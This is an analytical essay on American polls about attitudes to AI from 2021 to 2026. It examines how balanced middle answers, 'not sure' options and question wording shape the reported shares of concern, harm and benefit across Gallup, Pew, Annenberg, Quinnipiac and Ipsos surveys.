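Panel data can show whether middle answers last. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) used a telephone survey that asked registered voters in Florida about abortion early in 1999 and again that June. Interviewers asked whether people would describe themselves as pro-choice or pro-life, but some answered "neither" or "don't know". A total of 418 voters gave an answer both times.

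The totals barely changed. Pro-choice answers went from 222 to 218, pro-life answers from 155 to 153, "neither" from 28 to 36 and "don't know" from 13 to 11. Eight people changing their answers could have produced these changes, but 104 people did, a quarter of the sample, and 41 of them switched between pro-choice and pro-life.

| First answer | People | Same answer in June | Share who stayed | Share expected by luck |
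|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice | 222 | 181 | 82% | 52% |
| Pro-life | 155 | 123 | 79% | 37% |
| Neither | 28 | 8 | 29% | 9% |
| Don't know | 13 | 2 | 15% | 3% |

The last column adjusts for the size of each group. If people's second answers had nothing to do with their first, 52% of the pro-choice group would still have repeated their answer, because 52% of all answers in June were pro-choice. People in the "neither" group repeated their answer more often than expected by chance, but by a much smaller margin than people on the two sides. Of the 36 people who chose "neither" in June, 28 were new to the group, and most of those came from one of the two sides. The group had grown by eight people, although most of its original members had left.

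With only 28 people in the group, the true share who keep their answer could be anywhere from about 15% to 47%. A more serious problem is that nearly everyone had taken a side on abortion in 1999, and the question offered no middle option. The few who gave a middle answer anyway were probably unusual. On AI, half the public chooses a balanced answer that the question offers, and there is no reason to expect 71% of them to change their answer within months.

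The latent scale gives a better benchmark for Gallup's question. Suppose that nobody's underlying opinion changes but people's answers wobble, so that the same person's positions on the scale on two occasions have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean no wobble. With the 2023 shares, about 28 people in 100 would give a different answer the second time, while the totals stayed at 40/50/10. About 71% of the middle group would repeat their answer, compared with 75% of the critics. If Gallup found that 70% of its middle group repeated their answer, the group could well consist of people with a real position near the centre. If only a little over half did, their answers would be close to random.

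Researchers disagree about what these changes in answers mean. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse concluded from people's shifting answers that many had no real attitudes. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague survey questions produce much of the instability. Luttrell and colleagues concede that with a single question about abortion they couldn't separate real changes of mind from measurement error. In *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, Dias (2025) looked for evidence in two panels with more than 22,000 people that stable opinions rest on deeper values than unstable ones, and found none that was compelling. Someone who moves away from a neutral answer about AI after a year may therefore have been just as serious about the subject as someone who stays neutral.

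The reasons for a middle answer may predict its stability better than the answer itself. Earlier studies disagreed on whether ambivalent people change their minds more often, and Luttrell and colleagues think certainty explains the disagreement. They measured ambivalence by how strongly people agreed that their reactions to abortion were sometimes mixed, and certainty by how strongly they thought their views were "absolutely correct". Among the most certain people, each extra point on the five-point scale of mixed feelings multiplied the odds of changing answers by about 1.5. Among less certain people, mixed feelings made no clear difference.

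This is a little surprising, because certainty usually makes opinions last. Luttrell and colleagues favour the explanation that people with mixed feelings react to whichever side comes to mind, and those who trust their reactions follow them further. On that account, the nurse who values AI for finding tumours and dreads it for her son's sake would change her answer more often if she were sure of both feelings. Her middle answer would look better considered than most, but it might still be a poor predictor of her next one.

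Agerberg and Christensen reach a similar view in *Beyond Black and White*, from research on uncertainty. They let respondents express how ambiguous their opinions were and surveyed them three times over a year. Ambiguous opinions changed more over time and shifted more easily in a persuasion experiment. But the changes often followed a pattern, and the structure of people's ambiguous attitudes helped predict them. If a growing middle were made up of such people, their answers would be easier to move, in either direction, than the answers they replaced, and forecasting the change well would require knowing which way they leaned.

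### Testing the trend against 2026

Gallup's latest survey lets us check forecasts made from the earlier totals. A straight line fitted to each answer over 2023, 2024 and 2025 gives 25/61/14 for 2026. Fitting lines to average opinion and to the width of the middle instead gives *m* = −0.21 and *d* = 0.87, or 26/61/14, so the more elaborate method adds nothing here. A forecast of no change from 2025 would have been 31/57/12.

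The result was 39% negative, 52% neutral and 9% positive. The straight-line forecast missed the negative share by 14 points. The forecast of no change missed it by eight points, which is twice the margin of error for a change between those two polls. Three yearly readings are a weak basis for any trend.

On the latent scale, average opinion fell by 0.19 (±0.09) between 2025 and 2026, back to about its 2023 level. The width of the middle category hardly changed. If every American had become more negative by just a fifth of a standard deviation, about seven in every hundred would have crossed the lower threshold into "more harm", which would account for most of the rise in that answer.

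The neutral group in 2025 was also closer to "more harm" than its name suggests. If opinion roughly follows a bell curve, about 32 of the 57 people in the group were on the negative side of its midpoint and 25 on the positive side, with more of them near the "more harm" threshold than near the "more good" one. If opinion had worsened by 0.1 standard deviations, "more harm" would have gained between three and four points, while an equal improvement would have added only about two to "more good".

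## Pew's question on concern and excitement, 2021 to 2026

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, asks Americans how AI makes them feel, whereas Gallup asks them what AI does. Pew has asked a sample of adults nearly the same question six times since 2021. Respondents consider "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" and choose one of three answers. The results come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

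| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | under 0.5% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 1% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 1% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 1% |

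The balanced middle answer best fits people who feel both concern and excitement, though people who feel neither could also choose it. People with no opinion can only guess or leave the question blank, and no more than 2% of respondents leave it blank.

Pew's 2026 sample has a margin of error of ±1.8 points. Even if every wave were that imprecise, a change between two waves would have a margin of about ±2.5 points. Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by 14 points, while the middle answer fell by ten and the excited answer by five, so responses moved away from neutral. That period began about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The middle answer has stayed between 36% and 38% since August 2023.

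Average opinion on the latent scale fell by 0.30 standard deviations in those eight months, a larger change than the 0.17 rise in Gallup's results between 2023 and 2025. If the thresholds had stayed where they were in December 2022, this fall would have reduced the share of people in the middle by about six points. The rest of the drop in that share occurred either because people needed less of a lean to leave the middle or because their opinions had spread further apart.

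Concern also rose among people who had heard a lot about AI, by 16 points to 47%, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023). This group was less concerned than the average American in both surveys. Its share of the public grew from 26% to 33% between them, which on its own would have slightly lowered the national figure, so the group's growth can't explain the national rise in concern.

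### Opposite movements under a flat total

The national figures have hardly changed since 2023, but those for some groups have changed a lot. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. Among Democrats it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party. Most of the Republicans who stopped choosing the concerned answer probably moved to the middle one, since only about one Republican in ten was more excited than concerned in 2025.

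This may have as much to do with politics as with AI. In a separate survey in March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. People who trust the current government may worry less about a technology it oversees.

The age groups' answers also diverged. The next table uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The last column is 100% minus the other two answers, so it includes the 1% or 2% who didn't answer.

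| Age | More concerned, 2023 → 2026 | More excited, 2023 → 2026 | Middle or no answer, 2023 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% → 55% | 17% → 11% | 41% → 34% |
| 30–49 | 48% → 51% | 13% → 12% | 39% → 37% |
| 50–64 | 59% → 47% | 7% → 8% | 34% → 45% |
| 65 and over | 61% → 59% | 4% → 4% | 35% → 37% |

People aged 50 to 64 did move toward neutral. The share who were concerned fell from 59% to 56%, then 52%, then 47%, and nearly all of the decline went to the middle. The margin for a change in a group of this size is about ±5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 12. Ageing explains a little of the fall, because about a fifth of the group in 2026 had been in their late forties in 2023. If those newcomers were as concerned in 2023 as other people aged 30 to 49, they would have lowered the group's figure by about two points.

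Adults under 30 went the other way, and lost both excitement and middle answers. The two movements roughly cancel in the national total.

### Why Gallup's answers fell and Pew's didn't

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of people giving the negative answer fell nine points in Gallup's polling and two in Pew's. The seven-point difference between these declines has a margin of about ±4, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain it. A breakdown by age helps show where the two polls differ. As before, the figures for people aged 30 and over are estimates.

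| Change in the negative answer (points) | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, Gallup | −3 | +9 | +11 |
| Under 30, Pew | −3 | +8 | +8 |
| 30 and over, Gallup | −10 | −2 | +7 |
| 30 and over, Pew | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The two polls' results are close for young adults but differ for older adults, mainly over two periods. Gallup's older respondents became much less negative in the year after May 2023 and more negative again in the year after May 2025.

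The dates of the surveys could explain the first of these. Gallup's 2023 interviews ended 11 weeks before Pew's began, so if alarm was only briefly high during Gallup's first poll, Pew may have missed it. Pew has no survey from that spring to check this against. The dates don't explain the difference between 2025 and 2026, though. The two polls were only four to six weeks apart in each of those years, yet Gallup's negative share rose by eight points and Pew's by two.

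Pew's phrase "daily life" might lead people to think of themselves, while Gallup's question leaves them free to think of society. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative impact on them personally. A personal reading of "daily life" should therefore make Pew's respondents less negative than Gallup's, yet they are more negative in every year. The words "increased use" may matter more, because people who are content with the AI they have now can still worry about getting more of it, and can keep worrying each year as the amount grows.

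The difference between feeling concerned about AI and judging it harmful explains more. In 2024, 51% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 31% told Gallup it did more harm than good. If both samples represent the same public, at least 20% of adults were mostly concerned about AI without judging it mostly harmful. The same subtraction gives at least 12% in 2023, 19% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. Many of the people who stopped giving Gallup's negative answer in 2024 may have stayed worried while lowering their estimate of the harm.

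Pew's own surveys support this account of the levels. In February 2026, Pew asked people for a judgement about society over 20 years, and 40% gave a negative answer, close to Gallup's 39% in May. In June, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited.

The difference in wording explains the trend less well. Feelings would have to change more slowly than judgements, yet concern had risen by 14 points in eight months. Asking the same people both questions every year would settle the matter. Until a pollster does so, the difference in wording is the best available explanation for the disagreement, but it is unproven.

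### Changes in how Pew asks

Changes in question wording can also shift answers when opinion hasn't changed. Pew's 2021 question began with a definition that described AI programs as designed to learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, and later waves dropped it. These mild examples may have made AI sound more pleasant than the examples people would have thought of themselves. If so, removing the definition should have made answers less favourable. The excited share did fall by three points between 2021 and 2022, but concern rose by only one. Pew didn't compare the two wordings in a split-ballot experiment, so the true effect could be larger and hidden by a real change in opinion in the other direction. The wording change can't have contributed to the jump in 2023, because the wording was the same in December 2022 and August 2023.

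Pew also added some telephone interviews to its panel, which it had run entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024. Telephone interviews made up 181 of the 5,023 interviews in 2025 (3.6%). The share was the same in 2026, at 126 of 3,488, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026).

Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) reports a 2014 experiment that indicates the likely size of the effect. Pew randomly assigned 3,003 panel members to answer 60 questions, half of them by telephone and half online. The answers differed by 5.5 points on average and by 18 at most. People on the telephone gave milder answers. When they rated Democratic leaders in Congress from 0 to 100, 45% gave a score between 34 and 66, compared with 36% online. Telephone interviews should therefore raise the share who choose the middle answer and lower the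 share who are more concerned. But if 3.6% of respondents are interviewed by telephone, a difference of 18 points in their answers moves the total by only about 0.6 points, and the average difference moves it by 0.2. Even if Pew's weighting doubled the influence of these respondents, the effect would be hard to see in whole percentages.

Option order is a smaller worry. Pew swaps the two one-sided answers at random and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. People interviewed by telephone tend to favour the last answer they hear because it is the easiest to remember, so the order slightly favours the middle answer in those few interviews. Online respondents can see all three answers at once. Pew has published no test of option order on this question. Always putting the middle answer last might make its share a little too large or too small in every wave, but it can't produce a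 change from one wave to the next.

Panel conditioning, in which people change their opinions or how they report them because they have answered many surveys, is harder to rule out. Members who joined Pew's panel in 2014 had completed an average of 58 surveys by October 2020. Under one theory, each repetition makes an attitude easier to recall, firmer and more extreme, especially in people who had given the subject little thought. That would gradually reduce the share of people who choose the middle answer to a question about AI.

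In *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021) tested whether being on Pew's panel changes members' answers or behavior. After a survey on news habits in November 2019, they gave 1,000 members an 11-month break from the topic and invited 10,855 others to six more surveys about it. In August 2020, 57% of the rested group and 50% of the frequently questioned group said they followed government and public affairs most of the time. Amaya, Hatley and Lau think the lower figure is more honest, because people stop exaggerating once they trust the researchers. Joining the panel also seemed to make people slightly more likely to register to vote. They found no effect on party identification in the sample as a whole.

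None of those tests covered opinions about technology. The evidence closest to the AI question comes from NORC, which gave members of its own panel the same questionnaire twice, almost a year apart. The questionnaire included questions on attitudes to climate change, immigration and gun control. Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *Panel Conditioning*, report that people's answers became neither more extreme nor more moderate the second time, and that repeating the questionnaire had very little effect on "don't know" answers.

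The AI series shows little sign of conditioning. In theory, the effect should be greatest between the first and second time a person answers a question, but the share choosing Pew's middle answer rose by only one point between 2021 and 2022. That share has also held steady since 2023, although long-standing panel members have answered many more surveys in that time. Conditioning is gradual, so it doesn't easily explain a series whose one large change was quick.

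Who joins the panel may matter more for measuring indifference. Only about 3% of the people Pew tries to recruit end up answering a given survey, and those who join are more engaged than average. Amaya and colleagues found that between 76% and 82% of eligible panel members were registered to vote in 2018, against a Census Bureau estimate of 67% for all adult citizens, though that estimate is probably too low. Pew's weighting corrects for volunteering, voting and internet use, among other things, but people with little interest in anything are also unlikely to be interested in surveys. Pew's middle group, and probably Gallup's, contains fewer indifferent people than the country does.

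### Unsure people in a column of their own

Several of Pew's other questions about AI offer both a middle answer and "not sure," so they show how many people choose each.

| Subject | Survey | Negative | Middle | Positive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of American jobs in 20 years | August 2024 | 64% | 14% | 5% | 16% |
| The same | June 2026 | 71% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| People's ability to think creatively | June 2025 | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
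| Their ability to form meaningful relationships | June 2025 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Their ability to make difficult decisions | June 2025 | 40% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Their ability to solve problems | June 2025 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 17% |
| Society over the next 20 years | February 2026 | 40% | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| The respondent personally, over the next 20 years | February 2026 | 31% | 27% | 23% | 19% |

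The middle answer on jobs is that AI "will not make much difference", and on abilities it is "neither better nor worse". On the 20-year questions it is a balanced option, "equally positive and negative". On the four abilities questions, about as many people are unsure as choose the middle answer (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). If Pew had left out "not sure" and the unsure had all picked the middle answer, its share would have roughly doubled, and a reader could have taken one American in three for neutral.

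The two answers differ more sharply by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* reports that, on the question about society, 8% of adults under 30 were not sure, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over. By subtraction, about 30% of the youngest group and 29% of the oldest gave the balanced answer. If people chose the balanced answer mainly because they didn't know, it should be more common among older adults, who are far more often unsure. This is good evidence that most people who choose it when "not sure" is also offered are expressing a view.

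Removing the middle option has a different effect, because some people who would have chosen it apparently pick the negative answer or "not sure" instead. An earlier Pew survey offered no balanced answer, and 43% thought AI would harm them, 24% thought it would benefit them and 33% were not sure. The February 2026 question about personal impact offered one, and 27% chose it. The positive share was almost the same as before, while the negative share was 12 points lower and "not sure" was 14 points lower. The comparison is rough, since the earlier question was about harm and benefit and the later one about impact over 20 years.

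Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew offers a "not sure" option because AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. She compared people who choose it to undecided voters, who may make up their minds as the news changes. Answers to the jobs question fit her comparison. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points, while "not much difference" fell by four and "not sure" by two. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, so there is no sign that any undecided people who made up their minds became optimistic about jobs.

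### What the people in the middle have in mind

The simplest way to find out what people mean by "equally concerned and excited" would be to ask them. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports explanations from people who were more concerned or more excited in the 2021 survey, but none from the 45% who chose the middle answer. Of those who were more concerned, 19% mentioned lost jobs and 16% mentioned privacy, surveillance or hacking. Of those who were more excited, 31% thought AI could make life and society better and 13% mentioned saving time. One person could believe all of these things, so it would be easy to have mixed feelings.

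In 2025, Pew again asked for explanations, but only from people who had rated AI's risks or benefits for society as high or low. It did not ask people who answered "medium" or "not sure" to both questions, so reasons are again missing for the answers that are hardest to interpret.

The ratings give a rough upper limit on ambivalence. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of Americans rated the risks as high, 25% rated the benefits as high and 15% rated both as high. In the same survey, 38% were equally concerned and excited. Even if everyone who rated both as high gave that middle answer, they would make up only two fifths of the people who chose it. The other three fifths or more must have milder views on at least one side, or be unsure. Medium ratings were common, at 26% for risks and 41% for benefits, which suggests that a good part of the middle is mildly concerned and mildly excited.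 People like the nurse who is torn between tumour detection and her son's prospects are probably a minority of the middle.

The 2021 survey also asked about six possible uses of AI. For household chores, 57% of respondents were very or somewhat excited, compared with 9% for AI that makes important life decisions for people. The share who felt equally excited and concerned ranged from 16% to 27% across the six uses, far below the 45% for AI in general. Many people who chose the middle answer for AI in general, then, had a definite feeling about each use and reported the average. Part of the gap comes from the answer options. The questions about uses had "somewhat" answers on both sides, so people with a slight lean could avoid the middle. The general question had no such answers.

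In other countries, "equally concerned and excited" is often the most common answer. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, compared 25 countries and found that a median of 42% of adults were equally concerned and excited, 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. Each median is taken separately, so the three need not add up to 100%. "Equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries. The United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were among the most worried, with roughly half of adults in each more concerned than excited.

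The median country in 2025 looked much like the United States in December 2022, when 46% of Americans were equally concerned and excited, 38% were more concerned and 15% were more excited. This similarity does not imply that other publics will become more concerned, as the American public did. "Concerned" and "excited" may also differ in strength when translated, and people in some cultures may choose a middle answer more readily than people in others.

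## Five American polls of 2026 with different answer options

Gallup and Pew both put a single balanced answer between a positive and a negative one. Other pollsters offer no middle option, or several degrees of positive and negative. To see how much these differences matter, Roser collected five American surveys from 2026 that asked for an overall view of AI. In all five, negative answers outnumbered positive ones, by ratios ranging from 1.4 to 1 to nearly 6 to 1.

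Roser used only probability samples and left out the many polls taken on opt-in panels, which anyone can join. For a probability sample, the pollster picks at random from a list that covers nearly everybody, such as postal addresses or possible telephone numbers. Because the pollster knows each person's chance of selection, the margin of error has a clear meaning. Opt-in respondents have no known chance of selection, and some rush through surveys for a small reward. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which one in five young adults, those under 30, called the Holocaust a myth. Pew later put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, and only 3% did so.

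Researchers notice careless respondents who endorse a wild claim like that, but those who click "equal amounts of harm and good" look just like people who chose it after some thought.

The figures for four of the polls come from the pollsters' own releases: Gallup, Pew Research Center (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The fifth poll was conducted for ABC News and the Washington Post. Ipsos (2026) describes its sample, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the answers.

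| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults and margin (points) | How people answered | What they judged | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270, about ±2.7 | Online | Whether AI does more harm or more good | Two sides and a balanced option |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488, ±1.8 | Online, a few by telephone | How AI's increased use in daily life makes them feel | Two sides and a balanced option |
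| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320, ±3.5 | Mostly online, a few by telephone | AI's impact on the United States over ten years | "Very" and "somewhat" on each side, and a balanced option |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397, ±3.3 | Telephone interview | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | Two sides |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545, ±2 | Online | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Graded, up to "extremely" on each side |

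| Pollster | Negative | Middle | Positive | Unsure or no answer | Negative answers per positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 39% | 52% | 9% | not published | 4.3 |
| Pew Research Center | 52% | 37% | 9% | 1% | 5.8 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac University | 55% | none | 34% | 11% | 1.6 |
| ABC News (Ipsos) | 57% | none | 42% | about 1% | 1.4 |

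The ratio in the last column is sensitive to small changes when few people are positive. If Pew's 9% were 8%, the ratio would be 6.5, and if it were 10%, it would be 5.2, and both changes are within sampling error. A one-point change in Quinnipiac's 34% barely changes its ratio. Roser points out that Pew's ratio was only about two to one in 2021. Most of the increase comes from the excited share halving, since the rise in concern alone would have raised the ratio only to about three to one.

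### Different pollsters, similar formats

Comparing five polls that asked different questions can't separate the effect of the answer options from the effects of the wording or the sample. Some other 2026 polls help because three formats each appear twice.

| Format | Poll | Negative | Middle | Positive | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced or mixed answer, no published unsure share | Gallup, May | 39% | 52% | 9% | – |
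| | Ipsos, AI's impact on society today | 35% | a majority | 10% | – |
| Balanced answer, unsure people counted separately | Annenberg, February–March | 42% | 32% | 17% | 9% |
| | Pew, February, AI's impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| Two sides only | Quinnipiac, March | 55% | – | 34% | 11% |
| | NBC News, February–March | 57% | – | 34% | 9% |

The second Ipsos result comes from *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. The Washington Times (2026) reports the NBC News poll, in which 1,000 registered voters said whether AI's costs outweigh its benefits.

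Within each pair, the negative and positive shares differ by four points at most, even though different organisations asked different samples. Between formats, the positive share goes from about one in ten to one in three. Ipsos got both 10% and 42% in the same year, depending on whether people could call the impact mixed. A positive figure for AI therefore means little without the other answer options. There are only three pairs, and the wording changes along with the format, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the options alone.

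The two polls in Roser's list without a middle option also differ. Ipsos found eight points more positive answers than Quinnipiac, and almost everyone in its poll gave an answer. Quinnipiac's respondents could tell the telephone interviewer they had no opinion, while Ipsos's web respondents had to pick one of two sides or skip the question. Leaving out people without an opinion narrows the gap to four points, with a negative share of 62% in Quinnipiac's poll and 58% in Ipsos's.

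### Where the middle would go if it had to choose

Suppose that Gallup and Quinnipiac had measured the same opinion, and that everyone who took a side in Gallup's poll would have taken the same side in Quinnipiac's. Out of 100 adults, Gallup has 39 on the side of harm, 52 in the middle and 9 on the side of good. Quinnipiac has 55 on the side of harm, none in the middle, 34 on the side of good and 11 giving no opinion. Of the 52 people in Gallup's middle, 16 must then choose harm (55 − 39), 25 must choose good (34 − 9) and the remaining 11 must give no opinion. Of the 41 who take a side, 25 choose good, or 61%.

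The same subtraction works for the other polls with a middle option. For Pew and Annenberg, the starting group includes people who were unsure or gave no answer.

| Starting from | To the negative side | To the positive side | No opinion | Share of side-takers who turn positive | The same share, using Ipsos instead of Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 16 | 25 | 11 | 61% | 65% |
| Pew | 3 | 25 | 11 | 89% | 87% |
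| Annenberg | 16 | 16 | 11 | 50% | 57% |

This is weak evidence that most people in Gallup's and Pew's middle groups lean toward AI. For Gallup, good leads harm by only nine percentage points, with a margin of about ±7 from sampling alone, and there are several reasons to doubt that the polls measure the same opinion.

Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, while Gallup didn't specify who was affected. People rate AI's effect on themselves less negatively than its effect on society. ABC News reports that Ipsos respondents called AI bad for society by 57% to 42% but split evenly on its effect on them personally, with 50% choosing good and 49% bad. Pew found a similar nine-point gap in February. If Quinnipiac had asked about society, and eight people in a hundred had answered more negatively as a result, its figures would be 63% harm and 26% good. To match those figures, 24 in a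 hundred Gallup respondents would have to move from the middle option to harm and 17 to good, which reverses the result.

The Pew row is the least reliable, since worrying about AI is not the same as judging it harmful. In Quinnipiac's poll 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, so at least 14% of all adults must have been both concerned and expecting more good than harm. Some of them would probably have called themselves "more concerned than excited" if Pew had asked. They would then count as positive in Quinnipiac's poll and negative in Pew's, and the arithmetic doesn't allow for such direct switches.

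Interviewers may also affect the answers. Pew's experiment found that people give milder answers by telephone than online, and Quinnipiac's was the only one of the five polls done entirely by telephone. If respondents were reluctant to sound gloomy to a stranger, the 34% is too high.

The NBC poll avoids part of the problem because it asked one sample both questions. On the first, 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% a favourable one, which leaves 28% in neither group. On the second, 57% thought the costs outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite, which leaves 9%. The negative share was therefore 11 points higher on the second question and the positive share 8 points higher, while the ratio of negative to positive answers changed little, from about 1.8 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. In that sample, the people without a side on the first question seem to have leaned slightly against AI,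 like everyone else.

Quinnipiac's results by knowledge of AI support the same conclusion. Among the 19% of respondents who felt they knew hardly anything about AI, 61% expected more harm and 22% more good. Among those who felt they knew a great deal, 54% expected more harm and 40% more good. If many of the people who choose Gallup's balanced answer know little about AI, most of them would probably choose harm without that option.

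The claim that the middle leans toward good is shaky. A much safer claim is that the middle is less lopsided than the ends, and that is enough to show that dropping it exaggerates how lopsided opinion is. Without Gallup's middle, 81% of the remaining respondents are on the negative side. Even with the eight-point correction, which is unfavourable to AI, 24 of the 41 side-takers in Gallup's middle choose harm, or 59%. Adding them to the ends lowers the negative share to about 71%.

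Applying the bell-curve method to Gallup's totals gives almost the same figure. With average opinion at −0.53 in 2026, 70% of people are on the negative side of the centre. The method assumes that the two thresholds are equally far from the centre, but Quinnipiac's 62%, without the correction, implies that they aren't. The line between harm and good would then be 0.58 standard deviations above Gallup's lower threshold and 1.04 below its upper one, so people would need to lean almost twice as strongly to call AI good on balance as to call it harmful.

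Annenberg's answers fit this second picture. Gallup's 39% negative equals Annenberg's "very" (21%) and "somewhat" (18%) negative answers combined, while Gallup's 9% positive is close to Annenberg's "very positive" group alone (8%). Mild pessimists seem to choose "more harm", while mild optimists choose "equal amounts". But nobody has asked the same people both questions, and the match between totals could be a coincidence.

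### Annenberg's two surveys

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked its question twice in 2026, offering a balanced option and counting unsure people separately. For the first survey, the research company SSRS interviewed 1,330 adult citizens, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

| Survey | Negative | Balanced | Positive | Not sure |
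|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February–20 March | 42% | 32% | 17% | 9% |
| 16 June–19 July | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% |

This resembles Gallup's shift from the negative answer to the balanced one between 2023 and 2024, but it is smaller. The three-point change is also well within sampling error, since the margin for a change in a share of this size is about ±4.7 points if the two samples are independent.

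The true margin is smaller, because 1,241 people answered both times. Annenberg found that the negative share fell by 2.4 points (±4.8) when it compared the whole samples, and by 1.4 points (±3.7) when it compared the same people's two answers. Neither fall is distinguishable from zero. Annenberg doesn't report the same test for the balanced answer, but if that answer's margin shrinks in the same proportion, it would be about ±3.6. The three-point rise would still fall just within that margin.

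The survey could detect large changes in opinion. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months, and the neither/nor answer fell from 30% to 25%. Among people who answered both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points (±3.6). Many people therefore changed their minds about data centres that spring, while their expectations of AI in general hardly changed.

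Annenberg also reports a correlation of 0.64 between people's two answers about AI's impact on the country. It covers 1,089 people. The other 152, or 12% of those who answered twice, were presumably unsure at least once. Since 9% were unsure in the first survey and 8% in the second, about 5% must have been unsure both times. If being unsure in one survey had no bearing on being unsure in the other, fewer than 1% would have been. About half of the people who were unsure in the first survey were therefore still unsure four months later.

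The correlation also gives a rough idea of how firmly people held the balanced answer. Sorting opinions into five answers lowers the correlation slightly, so 0.64 suggests a correlation of about 0.7 on the latent scale. In that case, about half of the people who gave the balanced answer in the spring would have given it again in the summer, compared with 37% by chance and about 72% among the critics. Part of the gap arises because people in the middle can move to either side, while critics can move in only one direction.

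Two other results suggest that the balanced answer reflects a view more often than a lack of one. In the summer survey, 22% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month gave it, against 39% of light users and 37% of heavy users. Non-users were also more often unsure, at 15%, against 7% of light users and 5% of heavy users. In the spring, 57% of the people who gave the balanced answer thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a view that people with no interest in AI would have little reason to hold. The share was 83% among those who expected a very negative impact and 43% among those who expected a very positive one.

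### Comparing polls that offer different answers

Whatever the answer options, more people answered negatively than positively when asked about AI in general or its effect on society. Strong opinions leaned even further negative. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. In Annenberg's summer survey, 21% expected a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one.

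Narrower questions can produce a different result. Quinnipiac found an even split over AI's effect on people personally and a near-even one over health care, where 45% expected more harm than good and 43% more good than harm. Annenberg found that 57% expected a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one. When it offered the same answer options for the country as a whole, a majority of those who took a side expected a negative impact. A December 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service asked whether "programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America, and 41% said good, 40% said bad, 14% chose "neither good nor bad" and 6% were not sure. Naming a product that many people use may well bring to mind something friendlier than "artificial intelligence" does.

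The size of the middle depends heavily on the format, and so does the ratio. In date order, the positive share in Roser's five polls is 34% in March, 9% in May, 9% in June, 18% over June and July, and 42% in October. Plotting these figures as one line would give the false impression that enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the spring and reached a record by the autumn. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, repeats the March question and reports that 34% expected more good, the same share as in March, while 53% expected more harm and 13% gave no opinion.

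When the pollster or format changes, a difference in results should therefore not be read as a change of opinion. This includes the apparent drop in the middle share from 52% in Gallup's poll to 37% in Pew's six weeks later.

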